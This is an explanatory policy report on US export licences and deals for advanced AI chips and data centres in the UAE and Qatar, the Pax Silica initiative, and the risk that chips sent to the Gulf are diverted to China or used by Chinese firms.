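# Pax Silica and the US agreements on AI chips and data centres with the UAE and Qatar

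## AI chips, export licences and the US agreements with the UAE and Qatar

Since May 2025 the United States has agreed in several deals to let the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Qatar import large numbers of advanced AI chips and run them in data centres there. The biggest project is a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, which would be the largest AI data centre site outside the US. In January 2026 both Gulf states joined Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on secure supply chains for AI and semiconductors. Critics object that the chips could end up benefiting China, and that computing power on this scale should not be located in the Gulf at all.

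Headlines make it hard to tell how many AI chip exports the US has permitted, because the figures they report measure different things. For the UAE alone, these range from 35,000 chips to 500,000 a year.

### Chips, gigawatts and licences

An advanced AI chip is a processor that does many calculations in parallel, which suits it to training and running AI models. US export controls cover the powerful ones. Most of the chips in the Gulf deals come from the American company Nvidia. Its A100 was followed by the H100 and H200, then by the Blackwell generation (which includes the GB300, the chip in several of these agreements) and then by Rubin.

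Companies state the size of an AI data centre in watts because the electricity supply stays fixed while operators replace the chips every few years. The grid connection and cooling plant limit how many chips can run at once. A gigawatt is a thousand megawatts, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor.

An export licence is the US government's permission for a particular export of a controlled item. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls. The American seller needs the licence, so a Gulf buyer may have to wait for US approval even when it has the money and a finished building. Sellers have needed a licence for advanced chips bound for parts of the Middle East since October 2023. Washington already barred direct sales of such chips to China, and officials increasingly worried that the Middle East could become a way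 round the ban, Karen Freifeld reported in the 2024 Reuters article *US sets new rule that could spur AI chip shipments*. The new rule let a foreign data centre apply for "validated end user" status and, after a security review, receive chips under one general authorisation instead of a licence for each supplier.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the "AI diffusion rule", which would have required a licence to export certain advanced chips anywhere in the world and placed the first export controls on model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and that BIS would not enforce it, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Trump administration charts new path on AI export controls*. The 2023 licence requirement for the Gulf stayed in place.

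Chips reach Abu Dhabi or Doha in several steps, which news reports tend to conflate. A framework agreement is a political agreement between governments about planned cooperation, and it does not give anyone legal permission to ship chips. An authorisation gives that permission, by licence or by rule, and usually sets a maximum quantity. A company must then order and pay for the chips before they are delivered, and it may buy fewer than its licence allows.

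### The UAE framework and the Abu Dhabi campus

The US and the UAE announced the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership on 15 May 2025, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi. The partnership is a framework agreement, and its public summary, the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025), is four paragraphs long. The US agreed to facilitate closer technology cooperation, starting with a 1-gigawatt data centre inside a planned 5-gigawatt cluster. Both governments agreed to make UAE investment in the US easier and to set up a working group within 30 days. The trade newsletter Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE* dates the group's first interagency meeting to March 2026, ten months after the announcement.

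The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes who builds, operates and uses the campus. G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company whose chairman is also the UAE's national security adviser, builds the 10-square-mile site, which US companies operate with G42. The computing power is for US "hyperscalers" (the largest cloud companies, such as Microsoft and Amazon) and other approved cloud providers. The commercial case is that nearly half the world's population lives within 3,200 km of the UAE, close enough for a fast connection.

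Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, said that American companies would operate the data centres. Pablo Chavez (2025), in *U.S. AI Statecraft*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, instead wrote that the UAE owns and runs the physical facilities through G42, while US firms such as OpenAI and Oracle run the AI systems inside them. Chavez added that the details of who governs operations were still pending in October 2025.

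In return, the UAE committed to invest in, build or finance US data centres "at least as large and as powerful" as those in the UAE, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025). This commitment supports the UAE's broader pledge, made two months earlier, to invest $1.4 trillion in the US over ten years. The UAE also agreed to bring its national security regulations closer to American ones, including protections against diversion (the physical movement of chips to a forbidden user or country).

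None of these three government documents specifies a number of chips. Most accounts repeat a figure of 500,000 a year, which comes from a Reuters story of 15 May 2025 carried by Malay Mail (2025). In it, two unnamed sources described a draft deal that would let the UAE import that many of Nvidia's most advanced chips each year, at least through 2027 and possibly until 2030. G42 would get 100,000 of them a year, and the rest would go to US companies building in the UAE. The sources said that negotiations were continuing and that the terms could change. A later working group would define what counted as an "advanced" chip.

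There is some reason to think the sources knew the draft, because they also said that G42 would have to build a similar facility in the US for every one it built in the UAE, and the White House published a much similar commitment the same day. The chip figure, however, never appeared in an official text. By July 2026, Middle East AI News was nonetheless writing, in one passage, that the framework had "allowed" the UAE to import up to 500,000 chips a year. The figure is a reported term of a draft of the framework and does not authorise any imports.

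### Stargate UAE

The first gigawatt of the campus is called Stargate UAE, after the venture through which OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank are building data centres in the US. G42 is building it through its subsidiary Khazna, with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank as partners. In *Introducing Stargate UAE*, OpenAI expected the first 200 megawatts to go live in 2026 and tied the project to UAE investment in Stargate sites in the US.

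By December 2025, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs the Abu Dhabi state investor Mubadala, a shareholder in G42, had given a more precise date, promising the 200 megawatts for the third quarter of 2026, according to The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025). More than 5,000 workers were on site. That quarter seems to have passed without an opening. *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, an entry by the research group Epoch AI updated on 18 November 2026, still listed the site as under construction with 0 megawatts running. Epoch AI projected that the first two buildings, 200 megawatts together, would be operating in December 2026 and the full gigawatt around January 2028.

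Epoch AI's latest satellite image dates from November 2025, though, so the zero is inferred from a year-old picture and the pace of a similar Emirati data centre in Ajman. It is still better grounded than the most optimistic official figure. The UAE Embassy's mid-2026 page *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* lists a larger first instalment of 500 megawatts, all due in 2026. The November 2025 image showed two partly built buildings and no clear sign of a third. Epoch AI estimates that each 100-megawatt building takes about a year and a half, so any building begun after that image would be finished in mid-2027 at the earliest.

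The other 4 gigawatts may not be built on the same site. Iran attacked Gulf states with missiles and drones during the war that began in February 2026, and in April its armed forces named Stargate UAE as a potential target. Six people familiar with the plans told Reuters that the UAE was revising the project (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, 2026). They said the first phase would go ahead with added protection from air attack, and the rest would probably become a network of data centres across the country. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned and the specifics were under continuous review.

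### What the US authorised for the UAE, and what has arrived

Microsoft was able to bring chips into the UAE well before G42 was. Under earlier licences, it had accumulated A100, H100 and H200 chips there with the combined computing power of 21,500 A100s. In September 2025 it obtained licences for GB300 chips equivalent to another 60,400 A100s. Because one GB300 has the computing power of many A100s, the second batch contains far fewer than 60,400 physical chips. The first permits under the new partnership, made public in October 2025, included no chips for G42, according to The National's *US approves first Nvidia chips to UAE to deepen AI partnership* (2025), citing Bloomberg.

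On 19 November 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce authorised chip sales to G42 and to HUMAIN, the AI company that Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns. Its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* allows the two firms to buy "the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips (GB300s)". The words "the equivalent of", which the usual shorthand of "35,000 chips" omits, suggest that the limit applies to computing power, so a company could buy more chips if it chose weaker ones. The statement does not make clear whether the companies get 35,000 each or share them. Bloomberg's Bryan Pietsch (2025), in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*, reported 35,000 each, based on a statement that Commerce had emailed. Later coverage has followed that reading, which is probably right. Commerce made the approvals conditional on security and reporting requirements,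 which it did not publish.

Deliveries are the least documented stage. On 8 May 2026 the UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, announced that "the first batch of advanced chips" had reached the UAE and that more were on the way. He did not give a quantity or name a recipient (UAE Embassy, *Ambassador Al Otaiba Delivers Remarks at SCSP AI+ Expo*, 2026). He had just mentioned the November approval, so it presumably covered the batch. The chips may have arrived before the announcement. They were not the first advanced AI chips in the country, because Microsoft already had some there.

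### Qatar

On 14 May 2025, a day before the Abu Dhabi announcement, Trump and Qatar's emir, Sheikh Tamim bin Hamad Al Thani, signed agreements that the White House valued at "at least $1.2 trillion" in economic exchange. The largest items in Reuters' *US, Qatar deals to generate $1.2 trillion in 'economic exchange'* (2025) are Qatar Airways' $96 billion purchase of up to 210 Boeing aircraft and a statement of intent, mainly on defence, that could lead to $38 billion of investment. The agreements gave Qatar a weaker basis for obtaining chips than the UAE's framework, which at least named a data centre.

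Qatar has since gained a counterpart to G42 called Qai, a national AI company under the country's sovereign wealth fund. Qai is the only Qatari buyer that Commerce named when the chip deal finally came.

Commerce announced that deal on 23 November 2026 as the "Super Intelligence Partnership". The US would allow up to 300,000 advanced chips into Qatar through 2028, with up to 100,000 for Qai and up to 200,000 for data centres in Qatar that US companies operate. The deal sets conditions on physical access, remote access and customer checks. Two days later, Qatari media reported that Qatar and the US had signed a separate agreement and a memorandum of understanding on AI and critical minerals during a strategic dialogue in Washington (The Peninsula's *Qatar, US sign agreement and MOU to expand cooperation in AI* (2026)). Both are framework documents for cooperation.

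The 300,000 figure for Qatar counts as an authorisation, with a reservation about the wording. In November 2025 Commerce stated that it "has authorized" exports to G42 and HUMAIN, whereas the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) says that it "has agreed to authorize" exports to Qatar. On a plain reading, the US has committed itself to a ceiling and will grant the permissions in the years to 2028. The announcement does not specify a purchase, a seller or a delivery date.

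Morningstar's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026), a Dow Jones story, calls Qatar's approval for 300,000 chips an "order" and describes it as larger than the 35,000 chips approved for the UAE and for Saudi Arabia. Both figures are approvals, not orders, and the totals for Qatar and the UAE don't cover the same kinds of buyer. Two thirds of Qatar's chips are for American operators, whereas the UAE's 35,000 were for G42 alone and excluded the chips Microsoft had licences to bring in. A closer comparison is between Qai's 100,000 chips and G42's 35,000, but even that is rough, because Commerce set G42's ceiling in GB300s and named no chip for Qatar.

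### How much electricity the chips would need

Converting these ceilings from chips into megawatts lets us compare them with the data centres. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (Syed, Silaghi and colleagues, 2026) gives the plan for the Abu Dhabi campus as up to 5 gigawatts and 2.5 million Nvidia chips, or about 2 kilowatts per chip. A memo from the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, uses the same ratio, roughly 500,000 chips per gigawatt. At 2 kilowatts each, 35,000 chips need about 70 megawatts and 300,000 need about 600.

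| Figure | Step it belongs to | Power at 2 kW a chip |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million chips, whole Abu Dhabi campus | Framework (plan) | 5,000 MW |
| 500,000 chips a year, UAE | Framework (reported draft) | 1,000 MW for each year's chips |
| 100,000 of those a year, G42 | Framework (reported draft) | 200 MW for each year's chips |
| 60,400 A100 equivalents, Microsoft in the UAE | Authorisation, September 2025 | Not convertible: the unit is computing power |
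| Up to 35,000 GB300 equivalents, G42 | Authorisation, November 2025 | 70 MW |
| Up to 35,000 GB300 equivalents, HUMAIN | Authorisation, November 2025 | 70 MW |
| Up to 300,000 chips through 2028, Qatar | Authorisation, agreed November 2026 | 600 MW |
| Qai's share, up to 100,000 | Authorisation, agreed November 2026 | 200 MW |
| US operators' share, up to 200,000 | Authorisation, agreed November 2026 | 400 MW |
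| 21,500 A100 equivalents, Microsoft in the UAE | Delivery, before the 2025 licences | Not convertible: the unit is computing power |
| First batch announced in May 2026, UAE | Delivery | No number published |

The power needed per chip depends on the chip and on whether cooling and other overheads are counted. An Nvidia server with eight H100s draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.3 per chip. Overheads raise that to between 1.5 and 2.3 kilowatts, using Syed and colleagues' range of multipliers, which runs from 1.2 for an efficient new building to 1.8 for an ordinary one in a hot climate. Newer chips also do more computing per watt. Epoch AI expects Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts to hold the computing power of 253,000 H100s and the full gigawatt to hold that of about 2 million. Computing power would then grow eightfold while electrical power grew fivefold, presumably because the later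 buildings would get newer chips.

Chavez assigned around 100,000 GB300s to the whole first gigawatt, which would mean 10 kilowatts a chip. The New Arab's *'Stargate UAE' AI datacenter to begin operation in 2026* gives the same number for the phase that opens in 2026. At roughly 2 kilowatts each, 100,000 chips would use about 200 megawatts, so the figure almost certainly describes the first two buildings, not the whole gigawatt.

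G42's November 2025 authorisation therefore covers only about a third of the chips those two buildings can hold. The rest need other permission, which could come through licences for an American partner such as Oracle or through the BIS rule of July 2026. That rule lets G42 and other approved entities in the UAE receive such chips without individual licences.

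## What the Gulf states signed in Pax Silica and whether membership brings chips

The UAE had belonged to Pax Silica for almost six months when BIS issued that rule on 10 July 2026. Little in the rule or the Pax Silica texts suggests that the rule was a reward for joining.

### The Declaration of December 2025

The US State Department launched Pax Silica at a summit in Washington on 12 December 2025. Jacob Helberg, the Under Secretary of State for Economic Affairs, organised it. Seven countries signed the founding declaration: the US, Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom.

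*The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, 2025) is twelve short paragraphs long. Most of its verbs express attitudes, such as "affirm", "recognize", "believe", "encourage" and "seek". The signatories encourage partnerships along the whole AI supply chain, from mineral refining and energy to semiconductors, data centres and AI models. They intend to cooperate on investment security and to act, "as appropriate", against dumping and overcapacity. They also want to reduce "excessive dependencies", an implicit reference to China.

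The Declaration does not bind its signatories. It contains no deadline, no budget and no procedure for dealing with a state that ignores it. Singapore's digital development ministry, MDDI, described the Declaration as non-binding when it reported signing.

The Declaration does not mention export licences or quantities of chips. The closest it comes is a sentence in which the signatories "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of technologies shaping the AI economy. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, treats this as a reversal of the approach in the Biden administration's AI diffusion rule and notes that no licensing requirement is attached to the commitment yet. That seems a fair description of the change in tone, but a promise to "endeavor" does not change the 2023 licence requirement for the Gulf.

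But the signatories also recognise the importance of cooperating to enforce their policies protecting sensitive technologies from "undue access, influence, or control". US chip export controls are such a policy, so signing endorses those controls at least as clearly as it offers a government access to the chips they restrict.

### How Qatar and the UAE joined

Qatar signed the Pax Silica Declaration on 12 January 2026 and the UAE two days later, as the eighth and ninth signatories. The Australian text and the notice for a January 2026 talk by Helberg, Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026), list only the first seven signatories. Some accounts, however, put the UAE among the founders. NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential*, a repost of State Department material, lists it with the countries that inaugurated Pax Silica by signing the Declaration, and *Pax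 Silica*, from the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, includes it among the states that formed the alliance.

Membership then grew quickly. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline by ITIF, a Washington technology policy institute, counts 25 signatories of the Declaration by August 2026. A separate document, the AI Opportunity Statement, had 35.

That second document came out of a summit in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026, and people often confuse its list of signatories with the list of Pax Silica members. Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026) gives Pax Silica 35 members, although it also reports that Bahrain signed the statement without having been admitted. The signatories committed to AI regulation that favours innovation, joint research on energy and critical minerals, and easier flows of venture capital across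 borders. They also agreed to expand access to compute and to new data centres. Of the Pax Silica texts described here, this statement is the most favourable on computing power, and signing it did not require membership.

### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026 ten of the members went further. The seven founders, India, Qatar and the UAE signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity at a retreat that Helberg convened. Its subject is protection. According to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), which follows the State Department's release, it sets out a common framework for identifying two kinds of asset that the signatories will work together to safeguard:

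- sensitive technologies, meaning goods, software, materials and know-how whose theft or illicit transfer could give a hostile actor a military, intelligence or economic advantage
- critical infrastructure, such as ports, communications, energy networks and the digital platforms that coordinate them.

The signatories proposed five working groups on innovation policy, AI adoption across the economy, supply chain cooperation, secure hubs for supply chains, and the security and resilience of AI. According to Free Press Journal's *India Joins US-Led Pax Silica Initiative* (2026), Helberg told the Financial Times that the partners had agreed to treat the security of these technologies "as a shared responsibility". The article describes the aim as a joint list of critical technologies and supply chains. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign a week later.

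This text is more demanding for the Gulf states than the first. A joint list of technologies to protect would presumably include advanced AI chips, and Qatar and the UAE would then share responsibility for keeping the chips they import out of the wrong hands. That is still far from an enforceable duty. *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), published by Bureaucracy Times, a small outlet that follows US federal agencies, notes that the signatories left open how they would carry out their commitments.

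### What officials say membership is for

Emirati officials describe Pax Silica mainly as a place to invest and build trust. Saeed Al Hajeri, the minister of state who led the UAE's delegation in June, called it "a practical framework" for achieving ambitions shared with the US. He promised support through investments and shared projects, according to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE and US Deepen AI and Technology Partnership at Pax Silica Summit* (2026). Qatar sent Ahmed bin Mohammed Al Sayed, its minister of state for foreign trade, according to The Peninsula's *Qatar participates in Pax Silica Summit* (2026). That choice suggests that Qatar also sees the initiative largely as a matter of trade.

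Gulf money would be useful to Pax Silica. In March 2026 the State Department announced that it intended to put $250 million of foreign assistance into a Pax Silica Fund for critical minerals, manufacturing and semiconductor infrastructure, and it hoped private investors and sovereign wealth funds would add to it. Bureaucracy Times could not establish from public records how much of the $250 million Congress had appropriated or the department had spent. Partners with large state investment funds matter more because the American contribution is so uncertain.

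US officials describe Pax Silica as a way to unite the countries that host the leading technology companies. When a reporter asked Helberg about the UAE at the time of the June summit, however, he pointed to the bilateral AI Acceleration Partnership of May 2025, which is the agreement that deals with chips and data centres in the UAE. He said that "the work of that group is even more meaningful" in light of current events, according to The National (2026). The exchange is too short to support a firm conclusion.

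Chinese commentators see the initiative as an attempt to shut China out. In *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, Zhang Mengran and Zhong Jianli called the signatories an "exclusive small circle" that was "politicizing and blockading" the AI supply chain. They argued that leaving China out would raise costs, slow innovation and deprive the members' own companies of a market. The commentary carries less weight than a foreign ministry statement.

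They are right that China is the target, even though the San Francisco Declaration does not name it. Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026) also describes the signing as part of the Trump administration's effort to blunt China's edge in technology. But the declarations themselves restrict no trade, so "blockading" overstates what they do. The restrictions are in the export controls that the US and some of its partners already had. The group is also not fully closed to countries that cooperate with China, since Singapore and Kazakhstan have joined Pax Silica and also belong to the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025.

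### The rule that changed the UAE's access

The July 2026 rule, unlike any of these texts, is law. BIS published it in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, and it took effect immediately.

US export regulations sort countries into groups. Each D group covers a particular concern. For example, D:4 covers missile technology, and D:5 covers countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Group A:5 holds close partners, to which exporters may send many sensitive goods without an individual licence. Until July the UAE was in D:3 (chemical and biological weapons) and D:4. Only the D:4 listing mattered for chips. BIS enforces its licence requirement for advanced chips only for destinations in D:1, D:4 and D:5, and for companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever those companies operate.

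BIS took the UAE out of both D groups and put it into A:5. Left there, the change would have ended the chip licence requirement for nearly every buyer in the country. BIS did not want that, so it wrote the requirement back in for the UAE specifically and then exempted a list of recipients:

| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced chips | Other sensitive goods under A:5 | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence needed | Yes | None |
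| G42 and Core42 | No licence needed | No | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | No licence needed | Yes | None |
| MGX | Licence needed, with a promise of favourable review | No | Not applicable |
| Any other company | Licence needed, unless BIS adds it to the list | No, unless BIS adds it | Not applicable |

The exemption applies only when the company receiving the chips and every end user are on the list. State-owned corporations and government contractors do not qualify as government agencies. Khazna, the G42 subsidiary that is building Stargate UAE, is not on the list, so the chips there would presumably have to go to a listed company such as Core42, Oracle or OpenAI. The rule sets no maximum quantity, unlike G42's November 2025 authorisation.

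G42's position is less secure than that of its American partners because its approval could lapse on 6 April 2027, well before the first gigawatt of the campus is due to be complete. The American companies face no such deadline. In its explanation of the rule, BIS wrote that G42 and Core42 would have to apply again for approval if they failed to "become U.S. companies" by then, but it did not define what that involves. The note in the regulation itself is stricter, because the authorisation expires automatically on that date unless BIS gives notice otherwise. On a literal reading, G42 could become an American company and still lose its approval if BIS did nothing.

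MGX is an Abu Dhabi AI investment fund whose dealings have caused a political dispute in Washington. Sellers still have to apply to send semiconductors and servers to the UAE when the fund is involved, but BIS "intends to favorably review" those applications.

Controls on end uses and end users still apply to countries on the list. An exporter needs a licence if, for instance, the chips are going to a party on the Entity List, a US blacklist, or into a nuclear weapons programme. The UAE's exit from D:4 did remove some restrictions related to missiles. Chinese companies operating in the UAE did not benefit, because the licence requirement depends on where a company is headquartered.

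BIS justified treating the UAE better by citing military cooperation against Iran and its allied militias, the country's status since 2024 as a Major Defense Partner, and its "key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran in 2026. It also cited more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the US, the UAE's importance as a trading hub, and its export control system, which a BIS officer stationed there helps to monitor. BIS described licence-free access to the chips as consistent with the US-UAE framework of May 2025, and the rule does not mention Pax Silica.

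### Does membership bring chips?

If joining Pax Silica opened the way to chips, members should do better than non-members, and they should do better after joining than before. The record so far is mixed at best:

| State | Signed the Declaration | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | 14 January 2026 | G42 authorised November 2025; licence-free access for listed recipients July 2026 |
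| Saudi Arabia | Not among the signatories | HUMAIN authorised November 2025 |
| Qatar | 12 January 2026 | Authorisation agreed November 2026 |
| Israel | 12 December 2025 | Not in A:5 in July 2026; reported chip deal November 2026 |
| Singapore | 12 December 2025 | New licence requirements November 2026 |

The US Commerce Department approved chip exports to the UAE's G42 and Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN three weeks before the Pax Silica Declaration was open for signature, so membership cannot have been a condition. HUMAIN's approval is the stronger evidence because Saudi Arabia has not joined, whereas the UAE did so soon afterwards.

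Qatar and the UAE signed Pax Silica within two days of each other. In July, six months later, BIS rewrote its rules for the UAE but left Qatar's position unchanged. Qatar did not get its own chip deal until November, ten months after joining. Since both countries were members in July, membership does not explain why BIS treated them differently. The reasons BIS listed, above all the 2025 framework, are more likely explanations.

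Israel is weak evidence against the idea that membership brings chips. It was a founding signatory but was not in A:5 when the UAE entered that group, so founding Pax Silica had not brought it that status. But Israel had long been in A:6, which BIS also exempts from the chip licence requirement. Its absence from A:5 is therefore evidence about access to military and other sensitive goods, but shows very little about access to chips.

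Singapore is the strongest evidence against the idea that membership protects a country's access to chips. It signed both declarations, but in the same week as the second, BIS issued a rule that put Singapore under new chip licence requirements.

Membership could still bring an indirect benefit, and there is some circumstantial evidence for one. The UAE's delegation to the June summit included three Abu Dhabi companies: G42, Core42 and MGX. Two weeks later BIS exempted G42 and Core42 from chip licences and promised MGX a favourable review. But any Emirati delegation on AI would include these companies, and any chip rule for the UAE would have to deal with them. Two weeks is also a short time to conceive and clear a change of this size, so the idea probably predates the summit, though the summit may have helped to settle the details.

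Pax Silica also gives Gulf companies a forum to show that they can be trusted with chips. In February 2026 G42 proposed replacing periodic audits with a system that would continuously verify where its American chips were, who controlled them and whether their use was authorised. It pitched the system as a model for other Pax Silica countries, according to Middle East AI News. If US officials accepted such a system, approvals would be easier to defend. So far it is a proposal from a company with an interest in the outcome, and BIS did not cite it in July.

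Qatar offers the best evidence of a link between membership and chips. It signed the San Francisco Declaration eight days before the US Commerce Department announced its chip deal, and it has connected its cooperation with the US that November to Pax Silica. Dow Jones reported that Israel, another signatory, was part of the same round of chip approvals. A US official deciding on Qatar's chips could cite Qatar's new commitment to protect sensitive technology, but Singapore had made the same commitment on the same day. A simpler explanation is that Washington invites into Pax Silica many of the states to which it already wants to sell, because they have money, energy and a wish to work with American companies. States would then often get both membership and chips without either causing the other.

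Standing in Pax Silica could affect access to chips through one formal channel. The State Department runs the initiative, while the Commerce Department controls exports. Under the July rule, when another company in the UAE asks to join the list of those that can receive chips without a licence, the Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide and must consult the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The rule does not require any of them to consider Pax Silica, and the procedure covers only the UAE.

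## Whether China could obtain or use chips sent to the Gulf

The July 2026 rule lets G42 import advanced AI chips without applying to BIS for each shipment, so keeping them from China now depends mostly on what happens after delivery. Chinese organisations could benefit from the chips in three ways, and a safeguard against one may not prevent the others.

| Route | What would have to happen | What would reveal it |
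|---|---|---|
| Diversion | Someone removes chips from a Gulf data centre, or redirects them on the way there, and ships them to China | A count of the chips against delivery records; customs data; chips turning up in Chinese purchasing records |
| Remote access | A Chinese company rents computing time in the Gulf, perhaps through a subsidiary or a reseller | Records of who the customers are, who owns them and how much they use; a count of the chips would find them all in place |
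| Model theft | An intruder or an employee copies an AI model stored in a Gulf data centre | Logs of access and outgoing data, if someone checks them; the original stays where it was |

The critics argue that Chinese buyers want chips they can't lawfully import, that they could get them through the Gulf's commercial and technical ties to China, and that the safeguards, or their enforcement, are too weak to prevent it.

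C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, has documented Chinese demand for AI chips. In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, a Republican who then chaired the House of Representatives' committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked the Commerce Department to investigate G42 over its ties to China. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, complained in May 2025 that nobody had made clear how the Gulf states would keep the chips from China.

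### Chinese demand and the known smuggling routes

There is strong evidence of Chinese demand for restricted chips. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported a black-market price of $2.8 million for a rack of Nvidia B300s. C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of these institutions have ties to the Chinese government and defence industry.

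China can lawfully buy some advanced chips because BIS agreed in January 2026 to review licences for H200-class chips case by case. The first H200s for ByteDance and Tencent arrived in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company's US allowance is thought to be up to 100,000 chips, most of which must stay outside mainland China. Chinese companies therefore have a lawful reason to look for data centre space abroad.

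Estimates of how many chips China has obtained unlawfully vary widely, partly because they count different things:

- Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security in 2025, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000.
- The research firm SemiAnalysis puts the restricted Nvidia chips that have reached China at more than 1.5 gigawatts, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). At 2 kilowatts each, that would be about 750,000 chips.
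- An industry source told Reuters that hundreds of thousands of chips may have gone to Chinese-linked companies outside China, as The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole* relates. Those chips did not have to enter China to be useful.

None of these figures shows how many chips, if any, passed through the Gulf. The 50 shipments that C4ADS identified, worth about $13.4 million, went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. C4ADS also examined Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that reportedly imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware and whose owners may have ties to China. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and says that some of those chips may have gone to China.

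The one public allegation about the UAE dates from January 2025, when an unnamed source told Reuters that organised smuggling of AI chips to China had been tracked out of Malaysia, Singapore and the UAE. The source gave no quantity and named no company. US officials say they have found no diversion from the UAE. In November 2026 BIS listed Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil as having a higher-than-normal risk of diversion, but not the UAE or Qatar. That list is weaker evidence than trade records, because the administration that wrote it had already promised chips to the UAE and was about to promise them to Qatar.

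Defenders of the deals also argue that diversion from a large data centre would be easy to spot. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said in 2025 that the server racks are eight feet tall and weigh two tons, so an inspector can simply count them. Such a count would be feasible for the 35,000 chips that Commerce authorised for G42. A full rack holds 72 GB300s, so the chips would fill fewer than 500 racks, and a missing rack would leave a visible gap.

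An inspector can only count chips that have arrived. The July rule does not require the traders and freight companies that handle them on the way to be approved entities, and trade intermediaries are central to the Southeast Asian cases. Diversion in transit is therefore a more plausible risk than theft from the Abu Dhabi campus. To detect it, BIS would need to match sellers' records with deliveries.

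### G42's ties to China

G42 used to have close links with Chinese companies. It held a stake in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, used Huawei equipment and worked with the genomics company BGI. Much of its work with Chinese partners was AI research, according to Fortune (2023). Gallagher alleged that G42 and its chief executive, Peng Xiao, were also connected to companies that support China's military. G42 denied this.

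By then G42 was already cutting these ties. Xiao said in December 2023 that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides, and its investment arm sold its Chinese holdings soon afterwards. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and its president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. In return G42 agreed to remove Huawei equipment from its systems, run its AI services on Microsoft's cloud and accept security terms negotiated with the US and UAE governments.

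These concessions were substantial, so the old ties are poor evidence of what G42 would do today. It has far more to lose now, because a diversion scandal could cut it off from the American chips on which its whole business depends. But its motives were partly commercial. Xiao also justified dropping Chinese AI partners by saying that "they're not leaders in this domain", and that reason would weaken if Chinese technology caught up.

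Chinese technology remains common in the region outside G42. Emirati telecoms companies have built mobile networks with Huawei equipment, and Alibaba's cloud business runs data centres in Dubai. This does not give either Chinese company access to chips in G42's buildings, but many Chinese companies have offices, engineers and customers in the UAE. These commercial ties matter more for remote access than for smuggling, because a Chinese company's local subsidiary could look like any other customer for computing time.

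### The security conditions in the deals

Only the headings of the conditions in Qatar's deal and in G42's 2025 authorisation are public. One of Qatar's conditions is know-your-customer checks, which require an operator to establish who its customers are and who owns them. Commerce has not published the terms, such as how often inspectors may visit or whether a Chinese customer may rent any chips. By contrast, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets out the conditions for selling H200-class chips to China itself.

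The July rule may have weakened the conditions on chips sent to the UAE. Commerce can attach conditions to a licence, but G42 no longer needs one for new shipments, and the rule's text in the Federal Register contains no security requirements for data centres. The two governments may have agreed on some privately. If they did not, chips that arrived under the 2025 licence are subject to stricter terms than chips that arrive under the rule. Qatar's buyers still need licences, so Commerce can write conditions into each one.

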